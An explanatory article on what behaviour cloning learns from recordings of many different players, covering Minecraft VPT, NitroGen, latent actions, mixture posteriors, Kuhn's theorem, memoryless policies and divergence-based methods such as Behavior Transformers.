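# What a policy learns when it imitates many different people

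## Learning to act from recordings of many people

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a skill from recordings of people using it, rather than from a reward signal or rules written by a programmer. When the recordings show a single skilled person, the goal is for the system to do what that person would do. Since 2022, however, several research groups have trained game-playing systems on tens of thousands of hours of video from the public internet. The players in those videos range from novices to experts and have different goals, so it is unclear which of them the system imitates, or whether it imitates any individual player at all.

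A policy is a function that assigns a probability to each possible action, based on what the agent has observed. In a computer game, the observations are the images on the screen, and the actions are key presses and mouse movements. A demonstrator is a person whose recorded behavior serves as training data. Behavior cloning uses supervised learning to train a policy to predict the demonstrators' recorded actions. Kanervisto, Pussinen and Hautamäki (2020) tested it on twelve games in *Benchmarking End-to-End Behavioural Cloning on Video Games*. They liked that it doesn't require modifying the game and that the same tools work across games.

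The usual training objective is the negative log-likelihood of the recorded actions:

L(θ) = − Σₜ log π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ)

Here θ stands for the policy's adjustable parameters, oₜ for the screen image at time t, and aₜ for the action the player took at that moment. The term π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ) is the probability the policy gave that action after seeing the images so far. If that probability is one half, the penalty for the step is 0.69; if it is one in a hundred, the penalty is 4.6. Training changes θ to make the sum of these penalties as small as possible. The sum has no term for whether an action was good or who took it.

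Cloning has a well-known weakness called distributional shift. A policy's small mistakes lead it into situations that no demonstrator recorded, so it has nothing to imitate. *Playing Minecraft with Behavioural Cloning* (2020) describes a competition entry that used cloning alone despite this and finished fifth of ten finalists, from a field of 40.

### The VPT pipeline

Web video poses a more basic problem, because it shows the screen but not which keys the player pressed. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) found an inexpensive way around this for Minecraft, a game in which players gather blocks and turn them into tools and buildings.

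Baker and colleagues began with an inverse dynamics model, which uses the frames before and after an action to infer what the action was. This is much easier than cloning because the later frames show the action's effects. If the inventory screen appears in the next frame, the player must have pressed the inventory key. A policy is given only past frames, so it has to predict whether the player was about to open the inventory. On the same data, they found the inverse model about a hundred times more data-efficient than a cloned policy.

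The team hired contractors on a freelancing site at $20 an hour to make the labeled recordings. The job required no prior experience of Minecraft, and the main instruction was to play as they normally would in survival mode, where a player starts with nothing and has to gather or craft every item. The team trained its best inverse model on 1,962 hours of this play. On contractor recordings held back from training, the model got 90.6% of key presses right and explained 97% of the variance in mouse movement. Later tests suggested that 100 hours might have been enough.

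The team collected about 270,000 hours of unlabeled video through web searches and rejected videos whose titles or descriptions contained terms such as "multiplayer", "timelapse" or "playstation". Five crowd workers sorted 8,800 still images into clean survival play, survival play with something laid over the picture (a logo, a subscribe button, the narrator's face), and everything else. A classifier trained on those labels cut the collection to about 70,000 "clean" hours. The filtering covered the picture and the game mode, but no step assessed how well the person played.

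The inverse model then labeled all 70,000 hours, and the team trained a policy with half a billion parameters to imitate the labeled recordings. Training took about nine days on 720 graphics processors. A policy like this, pretrained to predict what people do before any training towards a particular task, is called a behavior prior.

Human players do nothing in 35% of frames, while they wait, think or step away. Early clones did nothing far more often, in some cases in 95% of frames, so the team deleted idle frames from the training set. This made the data less representative of how people played.

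### What the untuned policy did

Baker and colleagues ran the policy, without further training, through 2,500 hour-long games, each in a new world. It chopped trees, sawed the logs into planks and sometimes made a crafting table, the workbench needed for most later items. It also swam, hunted animals, ate mushrooms, looted villages, and climbed by jumping and placing blocks under itself. A proficient player needs about 50 seconds, or 970 consecutive actions, to make a crafting table, so the policy could sometimes carry out a long sequence of coordinated actions.

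But it made only 0.19 of them an hour on average, compared with 5.44 for the contractors, and it got no further along the game's sequence of tools.

It is tempting to conclude that the policy had settled on the level of a poor player. The evidence does not quite carry that. Contractors and web players may differ in what they want as much as in how well they play, and someone forty episodes into a video series has little need of another crafting table. The picture matters too. Web video looks slightly different from the game engine in which the team ran its tests, and a version of the policy with only 71 million parameters, trained on the same videos, crafted more than the large one. Baker and colleagues suspect that the larger models had fastened on visual quirks of web footage. The low figure therefore mixes at least three things: whom the policy imitated, what those people were doing, and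 how well imitation survived the move to a new setting. (Further training on narrower recordings raised the crafting rate many times over, so the low rate was no ceiling on what the network could do.)

### Latent actions

VPT recovers real key presses, which requires some labeled play from the same game. According to *Pixels to Play* (2025), most robotics work instead infers a latent action. This is a learned code for the change between two video frames, used when the true action was not recorded.

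*ELA* (2026) describes the usual method. An inverse model takes the frame at time t and a frame k steps later and produces a code z. A forward model receives only the earlier frame and z, and has to predict the later frame. Training the two together makes z encode the information about the change that the forward model needs. A policy then learns by cloning to predict z from the current frame, and a decoder converts z into robot movements. The decoder still needs recordings with real commands, but far fewer. *GeoLAM* (2026) highlights an earlier system, LAPA, which learned a fixed vocabulary of such codes without action labels and also worked from human video alone.

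The weak point is that the code z may not represent the player's action. *Reconstructing Is Not Acting* (2026) points out that predicting the next frame does not determine which changes z encodes. In gameplay video, z could as easily encode an enemy walking past as something the player did. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey, adds that the size of the code vocabulary limits what the codes can express, and that inverse models like VPT's generalize poorly beyond the play they were trained on. Both methods produce a policy that predicts what came next in recordings of the same people, and neither determines which of them the policy imitates.

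### Who is in the video

The search terms that Baker and colleagues used give a fair idea of who made the recordings. They include "minecraft survival for noobs", "minecraft survival tutorial", "minecraft survival longplay" and "let's play minecraft episode 1", with a few variants in other languages. A tutorial for beginners probably shows someone who knows the game well and plays slowly in order to explain it. The host of a let's-play series may wander off, build something silly or take a risk to entertain viewers. A long uncut recording may show a competent player doing routine work for hours. The players in these videos differ in both skill and purpose.

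The uploaders are also a selected group. Most people who play a game never publish a recording of it, and those who do can discard sessions that went badly. Search ranking then filters what they publish.

The loss adds up time steps, so a channel that posted 300 hours of video counts 300 times as much as a player who posted one hour. The mixture weight of a demonstrator, or of a type of demonstrator, is their share of the training data. In web video, that share depends on hours recorded rather than the number of people, so a style common among prolific uploaders can dominate even if few players share it.

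The web page still gives the channel name, the title, the description and often captions of what the player said. The captions sometimes state an aim, and a small VPT experiment that fed them to the policy made it weakly steerable. The frame may show a score, a health bar or, in competitive games, a rank. The video doesn't include the key presses or any skill rating that the game does not display, and researchers have to guess a silent player's aim. The file also doesn't record how many attempts came before the published one, or whether the channel's owner was the person playing. Researchers who want such labels mostly have to record them during play, as *GameHorizon Suite* (2026) does for 21 commercial games by aligning video with the player's actions and with written instructions.

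Even the surviving labels mostly don't reach the policy. In the main VPT run, the policy's only input was the picture. The cleaning step had also removed frames with channel logos and webcam images, which are among the few visible signs that could distinguish one uploader from another.

### Two successors from January 2026

*NitroGen*, from NVIDIA and several universities, avoids the inverse dynamics model. Some players overlay a live picture of their gamepad on the video, with the pressed buttons lit up, and Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) trained a network to read these overlays. The network identified buttons with 96% accuracy on a test set with known inputs. The team then masked the gamepad so that the policy could not copy it. The dataset covers 40,000 hours and more than 1,000 games.

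Overlay software was first used largely by speedrunners, who compete to finish games as fast as possible, and has since spread to casual players. The team used keyword searches and hand curation to balance casual and competitive play and to cover a range of skill levels. They do not report a measured skill for any player, so the balance is a matter of their judgment. The raw collection holds 38,739 videos from only 818 creators, an average of roughly 87 hours per creator. The team then kept only stretches in which the player was pressing something at least half the time, about 55% of the footage. This probably shifted the mixture of players too, because those who stop to think lose more of their footage than those who press buttons constantly.

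NitroGen's policy predicts the next 16 actions from a single frame, so it has no record of what it was doing a minute earlier. The frames still contain livestream chats, subscribe prompts and progress trackers, so the policy could in principle learn to recognize the kind of channel. VPT's cleaning mostly removed such cues. Without tuning, NitroGen's policy completed a non-trivial share of 30 tasks in ten games. Pretraining raised success on a game absent from its training data by up to 52% relative to training from scratch. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) classes it with the few policies whose trained weights carry over between commercial games.

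Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, took the opposite approach and chose the people first. They collected more than 8,300 hours of play from "experienced players" across some forty games, recording key presses directly and instructing players to capture only active play. Automatic checks flagged recordings in which one key stayed down for over 60% of the frames or the player hardly acted. A small policy flagged recordings whose actions it assigned low probability, and human inspectors reviewed all the flagged recordings. Yue and colleagues call the result "expert gameplay", but the checks they describe test for working equipment and ordinary-looking input rather than for winning, and the small policy's check, if anything, leans towards typical players.

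The main result of Yue and colleagues concerns causal confusion, in which a policy predicts actions from things that merely accompany them. The standard example is a driving policy that brakes because its own brake light is on. They measured how much a policy's predictions changed when they swapped some of the frames for others from the same game. Larger policies relied more on the frames and less on repeating the previous action. Policies trained on more data did too, except at the smallest data sizes.

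A smaller experiment in Yue and colleagues' appendix is more informative about whom a policy imitates. They used an inverse dynamics model to label a set of public gameplay videos about ten times the size of their own dataset, pretrained a policy with 600 million parameters on it, and then trained that policy on the recordings of experienced players. It predicted held-out human actions substantially better than a policy trained only on those recordings, but people who watched both policies play did not significantly prefer it. Yue and colleagues guess that the web video had taught it movements that belong to other games and look odd in this one.

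The hour counts are 70,000 for VPT, 40,000 for NitroGen and 8,300 for Yue and colleagues. *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (2026) cautions against comparing such figures directly, because some projects count unique footage and others count converted frames or interface records.

### Three candidate answers

Suppose three quarters of the recorded hours in new Minecraft worlds come from builders, who gather wood and build a house, and one quarter from miners, who dig straight down. A policy cloned from all these recordings then starts in a new world. There are three simple accounts of what it might do.

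Under per-episode sampling, the policy in effect picks one demonstrator at the start of each game and imitates that person throughout. Out of a hundred games, about 75 would produce a house and 25 a mine shaft.

Under per-step switching, the policy in effect picks a demonstrator again at each step, so its goals change midway. At twenty actions a second, it would head for the trees, dig for a moment, turn back to the trees and dig again. Each key press would be one that some player might have made in that spot, but the whole sequence would not match any one player's behavior.

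In action averaging, the policy outputs an action between those of different demonstrators, which none of them would take. If some players steer left around a lake and others steer right, the policy walks straight into the water. This can happen most easily when actions vary continuously, like the angle of a turn, because there are always intermediate values to output, whereas a key is either pressed or not.

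Under both of the first two accounts, the policy has a three-quarters chance of heading to the trees and a one-quarter chance of digging on the opening frame of a new game. The accounts can therefore be told apart only by letting the policy keep playing and checking whether, if it started out mining, it is still mining a minute later.

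## What imitation converges to when the people differ

To see what cloning makes of a crowd, it helps to clear away the practical obstacles. Suppose that the recordings are unlimited and that the network can represent any probability distribution. Whatever the policy learns then comes from the training objective and the mixture of people. (Models too rigid to fit the data bring problems of their own, action averaging among them.)

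*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) points out that many imitation methods implicitly assume a single expert, and that with several experts someone must choose whom to imitate. When researchers pool recordings and clone them, the training objective determines that choice by default.

At each point in a recording, the objective has a single best answer, which is to match how often players who had seen and done exactly the same things took each action next. If 75% of those players headed for the trees, a policy that gives the trees a probability of 75% has an average penalty of 0.56. The penalty is 0.69 for a policy that gives them 50% and 0.65 for one that gives them 90%. Statisticians call a penalty strictly proper when only the true frequencies minimize it, and *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2022) uses this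 property in its proofs.

*Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (2022) shows that the probability of a whole recording is the product of the probabilities of the player's choices and the game's responses. After taking logarithms, the responses contribute only a constant that training cannot change, so they drop out of the calculation.

In each situation it can distinguish, the ideal imitator takes each action with the same frequency as the recorded people did. Whom it imitates therefore depends on which situations it can distinguish, and above all on whether it can see the past.

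### With the full history

Let the policy see the history h, meaning every image and every action up to the present moment. Write wᵢ for the mixture weight of demonstrator i, and πᵢ(a | h) for the probability that this person takes action a after history h. For simplicity, let all episodes have the same length, so that a share of the hours is also a share of the episodes. The ideal imitator is then

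π*(a | h) = Σᵢ P(i | h) πᵢ(a | h)

P(i | h) = wᵢ Lᵢ(h) / Σⱼ wⱼ Lⱼ(h)

Here Lᵢ(h) is the product of the probabilities that demonstrator i gives to the actions in h, and P(i | h) is the posterior probability that demonstrator i is the one playing, given what has happened so far. The imitator averages the demonstrators' predictions, giving more weight to those who would probably have played this way.

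*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) arrives at the same weighted sum for a related problem, in which the expert knows something the imitator cannot see, such as which of several levers is the right one in a given episode. When the imitator learns from many people, the hidden information is which person is acting.

In the earlier mixture of three quarters builders and one quarter miners, if a builder moves towards the trees with probability 0.9 at each opening step and a miner with probability 0.1, the imitator's first move is towards the trees with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. After that move, the posterior probability of "builder" rises from 75% to 96%, and the probability of a second step towards the trees is 0.87. The probability of two such steps in a row is therefore 0.70 × 0.87 = 0.61.

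Per-episode sampling picks a builder with probability 0.75, so the probability of two steps towards the trees is 0.75 × 0.9² + 0.25 × 0.1², which is also 0.61.

The agreement holds for any number of steps and any set of people. Under π*, the probability of the next action is Σᵢ wᵢ Lᵢ for the history including that action, divided by the same sum for the history without it. When these fractions are multiplied along an episode, each numerator cancels the next denominator, leaving Σᵢ wᵢ Lᵢ for the whole episode. This equals the probability of the episode when one demonstrator is drawn with weights wᵢ and followed throughout, so the ideal imitator with full history does per-episode sampling.

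The definition of per-episode sampling includes the words "in effect" because the network need not contain anything that makes a draw. Two policies that give the same probabilities after every possible history behave identically, even if they work differently inside.

The result also doesn't depend on how we count demonstrators. Someone who builds on Mondays and mines on Fridays can count as one demonstrator or two, and π* is the same, because it reproduces only the distribution of whole episodes in the data. "One person" here means someone playing consistently for one episode, with the skill and aims they had that day.

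With finite data, the match is approximate. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) bounds the error for n recorded episodes and a finite set Π of candidate policies. With probability at least 1 − δ, the squared Hellinger distance (a measure of how much two distributions differ) between the imitator's episodes and the expert's is at most 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n. The bound concerns whole episodes rather than single actions, and their length does not appear in it. It assumes one expert, but it also applies to a crowd here, because π* is itself a policy and the recordings look exactly as if π* had produced them. For a network with half a billion parameters, the bound is far too loose to give a useful number, but doubling the number of episodes still halves the guaranteed error.

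### Kuhn's theorem

Game theorists had established this equivalence by 1953, when Harold Kuhn published a theorem relating mixed strategies to behavior strategies. A player with a mixed strategy picks a complete plan at random before the game and follows it, while a player with a behavior strategy randomizes separately at each decision. Kuhn proved that for every mixed strategy there is a behavior strategy that produces the same play with the same probabilities, provided the player has perfect recall, meaning they never forget what they knew or did.

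Per-episode sampling is a mixed strategy, and a cloned policy, which outputs probabilities at every step, is a behavior strategy. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2025) restates the construction that converts the first into the second, for agents that see only part of their surroundings. The construction starts from a probability distribution over deterministic policies. After any history, it keeps only the policies that would have taken exactly the actions in that history, and chooses the next action according to the weights of those that remain. Every finite path then has the same probability as under the original distribution. This is the posterior formula in the special case where each person's play is deterministic, so a single unexpected action rules that person out.

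The construction also covers real players, who hesitate and vary, because a player who randomizes at each decision can be treated as a lottery over fixed plans. According to the lecture notes *Games in Extensive Form*, each plan's weight is the product of the probabilities of the choices that make it up. *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form* (Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier, 2021) extends the theorem to continuous actions, which include mouse movement.

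Without perfect recall, a behavior strategy may be unable to reproduce a mixture of plans. The same lecture notes give a game in which one player chooses left or right twice and, at the second move, no longer knows what the first one was. The player wants to play left-left half the time and right-right the other half. If p and q are the probabilities of going left at the first and second moves, this requires pq = ½ and (1 − p)(1 − q) = ½. Together these imply p + q = 1, but then pq cannot exceed ¼, so no behavior strategy produces this mixture.

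The game must also respond in the same way to every player, a condition that is easy to miss because the game's responses cancel out. Minecraft has a peaceful setting without monsters. If some recordings come from peaceful worlds, their players may walk around at night, and an imitator that follows one of them in an ordinary world will meet monsters the demonstrator never faced. Its episodes then no longer match anything in the data. Swamy and colleagues study cases like this, in which the hidden fact changes the world as well as the expert's behavior, and find that a cloned policy can settle on a wrong guess because it treats its own past actions as the expert's.

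### With only the current state

Now take the memory away. The policy sees the state, a complete description of the game at this moment, and nothing earlier. Its ideal prediction is again a frequency: out of all recorded visits to the state s, the fraction that led to action a. Let dᵢ(s) be the share of demonstrator i's time spent in s, and πᵢ(a | s) the frequency with which that person takes action a there. Then

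π°(a | s) = Σᵢ wᵢ dᵢ(s) πᵢ(a | s) / Σⱼ wⱼ dⱼ(s)

Each person's influence at a state is proportional to their share of the data times how often they visit that state. The weights are still a posterior over demonstrators, but they are conditioned only on the current state. In effect, the policy draws a person from this posterior again at every step, with odds that depend on the state.

Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008) proved in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* that such a policy earns the same expected reward as the lottery over whole people. Earlier algorithms returned several policies, with one to be chosen at random at the start, and they wanted to replace these with a single policy that would be simpler to describe.

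Their proof uses visit counts. An agent can only leave a state as often as it arrives there, so the visit counts of any policy must satisfy a set of balance equations, one for each state. Because the equations are linear, any weighted average of the builders' and miners' counts also satisfies them. Syed and colleagues then show that every solution belongs to a memoryless policy, found by dividing the visits to each state and action by the visits to the state. Doing this with the crowd's averaged counts gives π°. The imitator therefore visits every state, and takes every action there, as often as the crowd does on average.

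The total rewards are equal whenever the reward is additive, meaning that each step earns an amount that depends only on the state and action at that step. The total is then the sum, over all state-action pairs, of the number of visits times the amount earned per visit, so equal visits give equal totals.

Versions of the frequency result predate this proof. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) traces it to Borkar's 1988 work on countable sets of states, with later extensions to continuous ones. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, extend it to almost any policy with memory. They point out that it covers a dataset collected by many different policies, and a video archive is such a dataset.

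Laroche and colleagues also stress that the imitator's episodes differ from the demonstrator's. Their example has one state and two actions, "continue" and "stop". If the demonstrator always continues nine times and then stops, one in ten recorded actions is "stop", so the memoryless imitator stops with probability one tenth at each step. It continues nine times on average, as the demonstrator does, but one episode in ten ends immediately, and only about 4% have the demonstrator's length. The imitator can produce many episodes that the demonstrator never would, but Laroche and colleagues prove that it can still produce any episode the demonstrator did.

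The match in frequencies also depends on how episodes end. Syed and colleagues discount later steps. As Arenz and Neumann (2020) explain in *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods*, this is equivalent to an episode that ends with a fixed probability at every step. If every recording instead stops after exactly an hour, the result requires the state to include the clock. Suppose half the players stay in a valley for the full hour, while the rest immediately jump into a ravine with no way out. The crowd spends half its time in the valley. An imitator that cannot see the clock learns a tiny probability of jumping at each step, and on average spends about 63% of the hour in the valley.

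*Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) defines frequencies as long-run averages when play never ends. By that definition, no memoryless policy can divide its time evenly between being in the ravine and being out of it. A policy with any fixed, nonzero probability of jumping eventually ends up in the ravine for good, and one that never jumps stays out of it.

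A single game frame also doesn't show the full state, since it leaves out whatever is behind the player. Minecraft worlds differ too, so in practice "the same state" means a group of situations that the network treats alike. For a policy such as NitroGen's, which takes one frame as input, the formula describes a tendency rather than an exact result.

Some imitation methods aim only to match these frequencies. Adversarial imitation learning trains a second network to distinguish the agent's behavior from the demonstrators', and trains the agent to make the two harder to distinguish. Arenz and Neumann note that the second network usually classifies single steps, because standard reinforcement learning algorithms expect a reward at each step, and classifying whole episodes would provide one only at the end. Even an agent that meets this objective perfectly may combine steps into episodes differently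 from the demonstrators, whether or not it has a memory.

### Wood and stone

The gap between matching frequencies and matching episodes can be very large. For example, a game might have a single site and episodes of ten actions, each of which either chops one piece of wood or digs one piece of stone. Half the players only chop, and half only dig. A tool requires eight pieces of the same material. Every player in the data ends up with ten pieces of one material and can therefore make the tool.

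A policy with full history chops or digs with equal probability on its first action. The posterior is then certain, because no digger ever chops, so the policy repeats that action nine more times and can always make the tool.

The memoryless policy receives the same input at all ten moments. Half of all recorded actions are chops, so it chops with probability one half every time, independently of what it did before. All 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences are therefore equally likely. The policy collects eight or more pieces of wood in 45 + 10 + 1 = 56 of them, and eight or more of stone in another 56. It can make the tool in 112 of the 1,024 sequences, or 10.9%.

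Both policies gather five pieces of wood and five of stone on average, as the theorem requires. If wood sells for three coins and stone for one, both earn 20 coins on average, but the policy with memory always earns either 30 or 10, while the memoryless one usually earns close to 20. The tool makes their average rewards differ because its value depends on the running total, which can't be determined from any single step.

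The difference is larger on longer tasks. With a hundred actions and a tool that needs eighty pieces of one material, the policy with memory still never fails, while the memoryless policy succeeds about once in a billion episodes.

Mixing can also help. Suppose a different tool needs three pieces of wood and three of stone. No player in the data could make it, and neither could the policy with memory. The memoryless policy gathers enough of both in the remaining 912 of 1,024 cases, or 89%. Whether losing memory counts as a failure depends on whether the task rewards what individual people did or a combination of what different people did.

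The two policies also differ in training loss. A policy that was told who was playing could predict every action in this game, so its loss would be zero. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* makes the general point that a single policy without this information can do as well only if all the demonstrators behave identically. Here the memoryless policy has a loss of 0.69 at each of the ten steps, 6.9 in total, while the policy with memory has a loss of 0.69 on the opening action and zero afterwards.

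### The state as memory

Suppose the designers of the wood-and-stone game add to the state a counter that shows how much of each material the player holds. The memoryless policy then recovers completely. Its first action is still a coin toss, but only choppers reach the state "one wood, no stone", so the policy always chops there and keeps chopping until it has ten wood. The tool's value also becomes additive, because the final step and the counter together show whether the player has earned it.

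In most games, the current state similarly shows traces of what the player did earlier. Suppose builders, who make up 75% of the mixture, spend 20% of their time in front of a half-built house, and miners, who make up the other 25%, spend 0.1% of theirs there. The builders' weight in that state is 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15, and the miners' is 0.25 × 0.001 = 0.00025. A memoryless policy that sees the house therefore behaves like a builder with probability 99.8%. It will probably add to the house, which keeps it in states that builders visit. Deep underground, where miners might spend 60% of their time and builders 1%, the same calculation gives a 95% probability that it behaves like a miner.

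How much a policy loses without memory thus depends on how much of the past is visible on the screen. An open field at noon shows almost nothing about what the player was doing a minute earlier, so the policy chooses among activities in roughly the proportions found in the data. It can therefore drop a plan partway through, for instance while crossing the field from a mine to fetch wood for a ladder.

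### Rare states and experts

The same weights make the imitator more expert at stages where experts spend a larger share of their time than novices do. Suppose novices supply 90% of the recorded hours and experts 10%. Novices spend 1% of their time on a late stage of the game, such as mining for diamonds, and experts spend 50%. The novices' weight there is 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and the experts' is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. At that stage, the imitator therefore puts 0.05 / 0.059, or 85%, of its weight on the experts' behavior, although experts made only a tenth of the recordings. This doesn't require anyone to rate the players, because reaching that stage is itself evidence of skill.

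In situations that good players avoid, such as being lost in the dark without torches, most of the recorded behavior comes from weaker players. Suppose novices supply 90% of the data and spend 5% of their time in such a situation, while experts supply the other 10% and spend 0.1% of their time there. Then 99.8% of the examples the imitator learns from in that situation come from novices. Expert examples would be most useful in these situations, but the data contain very few.

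The frequency result implies that the memoryless imitator spends 5.9% of its time at the diamond stage, the same as the crowd's average and far below the experts' 50%. A policy that starts in a new world may therefore look like a poor player on most measures even though it has learned to play a later stage skillfully, because it seldom reaches that stage. This may be another reason the untuned VPT policy made so few crafting tables.

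Memory changes how expertise is distributed across episodes. An imitator with full history plays one episode in ten as an expert from start to finish, and spends half of that episode at the diamond stage. A memoryless imitator mixes novice and expert moves within the same episode. At the diamond stage, each of its actions has an 85% chance of being an expert's, so if a maneuver takes ten expert actions in a row, it completes the maneuver in about one attempt in five.

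## When different people's actions are averaged

The previous section assumed a network that can represent any distribution of actions. Many real policies can't, especially where actions are continuous, like a steering angle or the position of a robot's hand. Such a policy often outputs one action or one Gaussian (a bell curve described by its center and spread). Neither can represent a distribution where actions fall well to the left or well to the right but never in between.

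Suppose a road has an obstacle at position 0. Half the drivers steer to about −1 and half to about +1, each group with a standard deviation of 0.1. The distribution of their actions has two peaks, called modes.

Behavior cloning picks the Gaussian that makes the recorded actions most probable, which has the same mean and variance as the data. The mean is 0. The variance is 0.01 from variation within each group plus 1 from each group's distance to the mean, so the standard deviation is √1.01, or about 1.0. If the obstacle reaches from −0.5 to 0.5, this policy steers into it on 38% of attempts. A driver from the data would have to stray 0.5 from their usual line to touch it, which is five times the standard deviation within their group.

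Fixing the Gaussian's spread doesn't help, because fitting it then amounts to minimizing the squared error between the predicted and recorded actions, as Shafiullah, Cui and colleagues (2022) point out in *Behavior Transformers*. Predicting 0 gives an average squared error of 1.01. Predicting +1, as a real driver might, gives 0.01 for half the recordings and 4.01 for the other half, an average of 2.01. The loss is therefore about twice as large for the prediction that gets past the obstacle. If 70% of the drivers went left, the best prediction would be −0.4, which would still hit the obstacle.

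### Three ways to measure the difference

Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, trace this failure to the way a method measures how far the policy is from the data. Let p(x) be the probability of x in the data and q(x) its probability under the policy, where x may be an action, a state together with an action, or a whole episode. The three measures that matter here are the forward and reverse Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergences and the Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence:

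Forward KL(p‖q) = Σₓ p(x) ln [p(x) / q(x)]

Reverse KL(q‖p) = Σₓ q(x) ln [q(x) / p(x)]

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m), where m = (p + q) / 2

For continuous actions, integrals replace the sums. (Ke and colleagues' version of JS is twice as large, which doesn't change where the minimum lies.)

Forward KL averages over what people did and becomes infinite if the policy gives zero probability to any of it, so minimizing it produces a policy that covers every mode. Reverse KL averages over what the policy does and becomes infinite if the policy does something nobody did. Minimizing it tends to produce a policy that covers only some of the modes, which is known as mode seeking. JS never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69.

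Here are the three measures for two policies in the obstacle example:

| | Wide Gaussian, center 0, spread 1.0 | Narrow Gaussian, center +1, spread 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 1.61 | 99.3 |
| Reverse KL | 18.2 | 0.69 |
| JS | 0.40 | 0.22 |

The 0.69 is ln 2. The narrow policy always goes right and only half of the drivers do, so each action it takes is twice as likely under the policy as in the data. JS is lower for the narrow policy in this case, though Ke and colleagues note that it can favor either kind of policy.

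Mode covering leads to averaging only if the model isn't expressive enough to match the data. All three divergences are zero if and only if the policy matches the data exactly. A policy that can output a mixture of two Gaussians brings forward KL to zero by steering left half the time and right half the time. It covers both modes and almost never steers into the middle.

### Which methods minimize which divergence

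Ke and colleagues show that behavior cloning minimizes the forward KL between the demonstrators' episodes and the policy's. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), the best-known adversarial method, minimizes JS, apart from an extra term that rewards randomness. Arenz and Neumann show that a related method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, minimizes reverse KL. RKL-VIM, which Ke and colleagues propose, also does. They also show that DAgger, in which an expert labels the situations the learner reaches, minimizes an upper bound on total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between p and q.

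Reverse KL is harder to minimize from recordings alone. Forward KL requires only the policy's probability for each recorded action, which the network computes, but reverse KL also requires the demonstrators' probability for each action the policy chose, which the recordings don't contain. Adversarial methods instead run the policy and train a second network to estimate the ratio of the two probabilities. Ke and colleagues warn that this ratio has no upper limit, so a good estimate may require exponentially many samples.

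Because adversarial methods usually compare single steps, they can also underestimate the difference between whole episodes. Ke and colleagues prove that the step-level divergence is never larger than the episode-level divergence. For the memoryless policy in the wood-and-stone game, the step-level divergence is zero under all three measures.

Another approach first trains a flexible model to imitate everyone's recorded actions, then uses that model's probabilities as p. *Revisiting Generative Policies* (Zhang, Xue and colleagues, 2024) describes several such methods for recordings that come with rewards. One of them, SRPO, trains a single Gaussian to earn a high reward while keeping a small reverse KL from a pretrained model of the recorded behavior.

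### Ke and colleagues' experiments

The simplest test had one state and three actions, a, b and c. The expert chose a or b with equal probability and never chose c. Ke and colleagues allowed only three policies: always a, always b, and a mixed policy that chose a and b with probability ε each and c the rest of the time. Forward KL is infinite for the two pure policies, so the mixed policy has the lowest forward KL however often it chooses c. Reverse KL is infinite for the mixed policy and ln 2 for the pure ones. JS is lower for the mixed policy whenever it chooses c less than half the time.

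Ke and colleagues computed the exact divergences for every allowed policy. A pure policy had the lowest reverse KL, while the mixed one had the lowest forward KL and JS. This result depends on which policies they allowed. If they had included a fourth that chose a and b half the time each, it would have minimized all three divergences.

Ke and colleagues repeated the exercise on a nine-square grid with an undesirable center square and demonstrations that used more than one route. Reverse KL selected a policy that went right, along one of those routes. Forward KL and JS selected one that went up, which they describe as interpolating between the routes. The pattern was the same when they trained policies step by step instead of checking every candidate.

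Ke and colleagues' larger experiments, on simulated walking and reaching robots, don't test averaging, because the demonstrations came from a reinforcement learning policy and had a single mode. Both the reverse KL method and GAIL got stuck until the researchers added the task's true reward with a weight of 0.2. The two methods then did about equally well on three robots, and the reverse KL method did better on three others.

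### Policies that can represent several choices

A policy can avoid averaging by dividing the range of actions into bins and predicting a probability for each one. In the obstacle example, the bins near −1 and the bins near +1 would each get about half of the probability, and those in the middle would get almost none.

Dividing actions into bins works less well if the policy chooses each part of the action separately. Suppose half the drivers steer left and brake, while the other half steer right and accelerate. A policy that picks the steering bin and the pedal bin independently will steer left and accelerate a quarter of the time, and steer right and brake another quarter, though nobody in the data did either. Giving each combination its own bin solves this, but the number of bins grows exponentially with the number of parts. A robot with nine joints and ten bins per joint would need a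 billion bins.

Behavior Transformers avoid the explosion by using only combinations that occur in the data. An algorithm groups the recorded actions into k clusters, each with a center. The network predicts a probability for every cluster and a small correction to each center. During training, only the correction for the cluster that contains the recorded action counts towards the loss, so a driver who went left has no effect on the correction for drivers who went right. To act, the policy draws a cluster at random according to the probabilities and adds the predicted correction to its center.

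Shafiullah and colleagues train the cluster probabilities with focal loss, which reduces the penalty on predictions that are already good. This helps with rare actions, but focal loss isn't strictly proper, meaning the prediction that minimizes it generally isn't the true frequency. With the common exponent of 2, a choice that 75% of people make gets a probability of about 60%, so the policy overrepresents minority choices.

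In a driving simulator, the Behavior Transformer learned from a hundred demonstrations of driving around a building, half to the left and half to the right. It went left in 34% of runs and right in 64%. A regression policy trained on the same demonstrations to minimize squared error never went left. It went right in 98% of runs and reached the goal in all of those. This doesn't match the simple account, in which the policy averages left and right and drives into the building.

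Regression did much worse in a task where a robot arm had to push two blocks into two squares, in any order. The regression policy reached one block in 67% of runs but never reached the second. The Behavior Transformer pushed both blocks into squares in 71% of runs.

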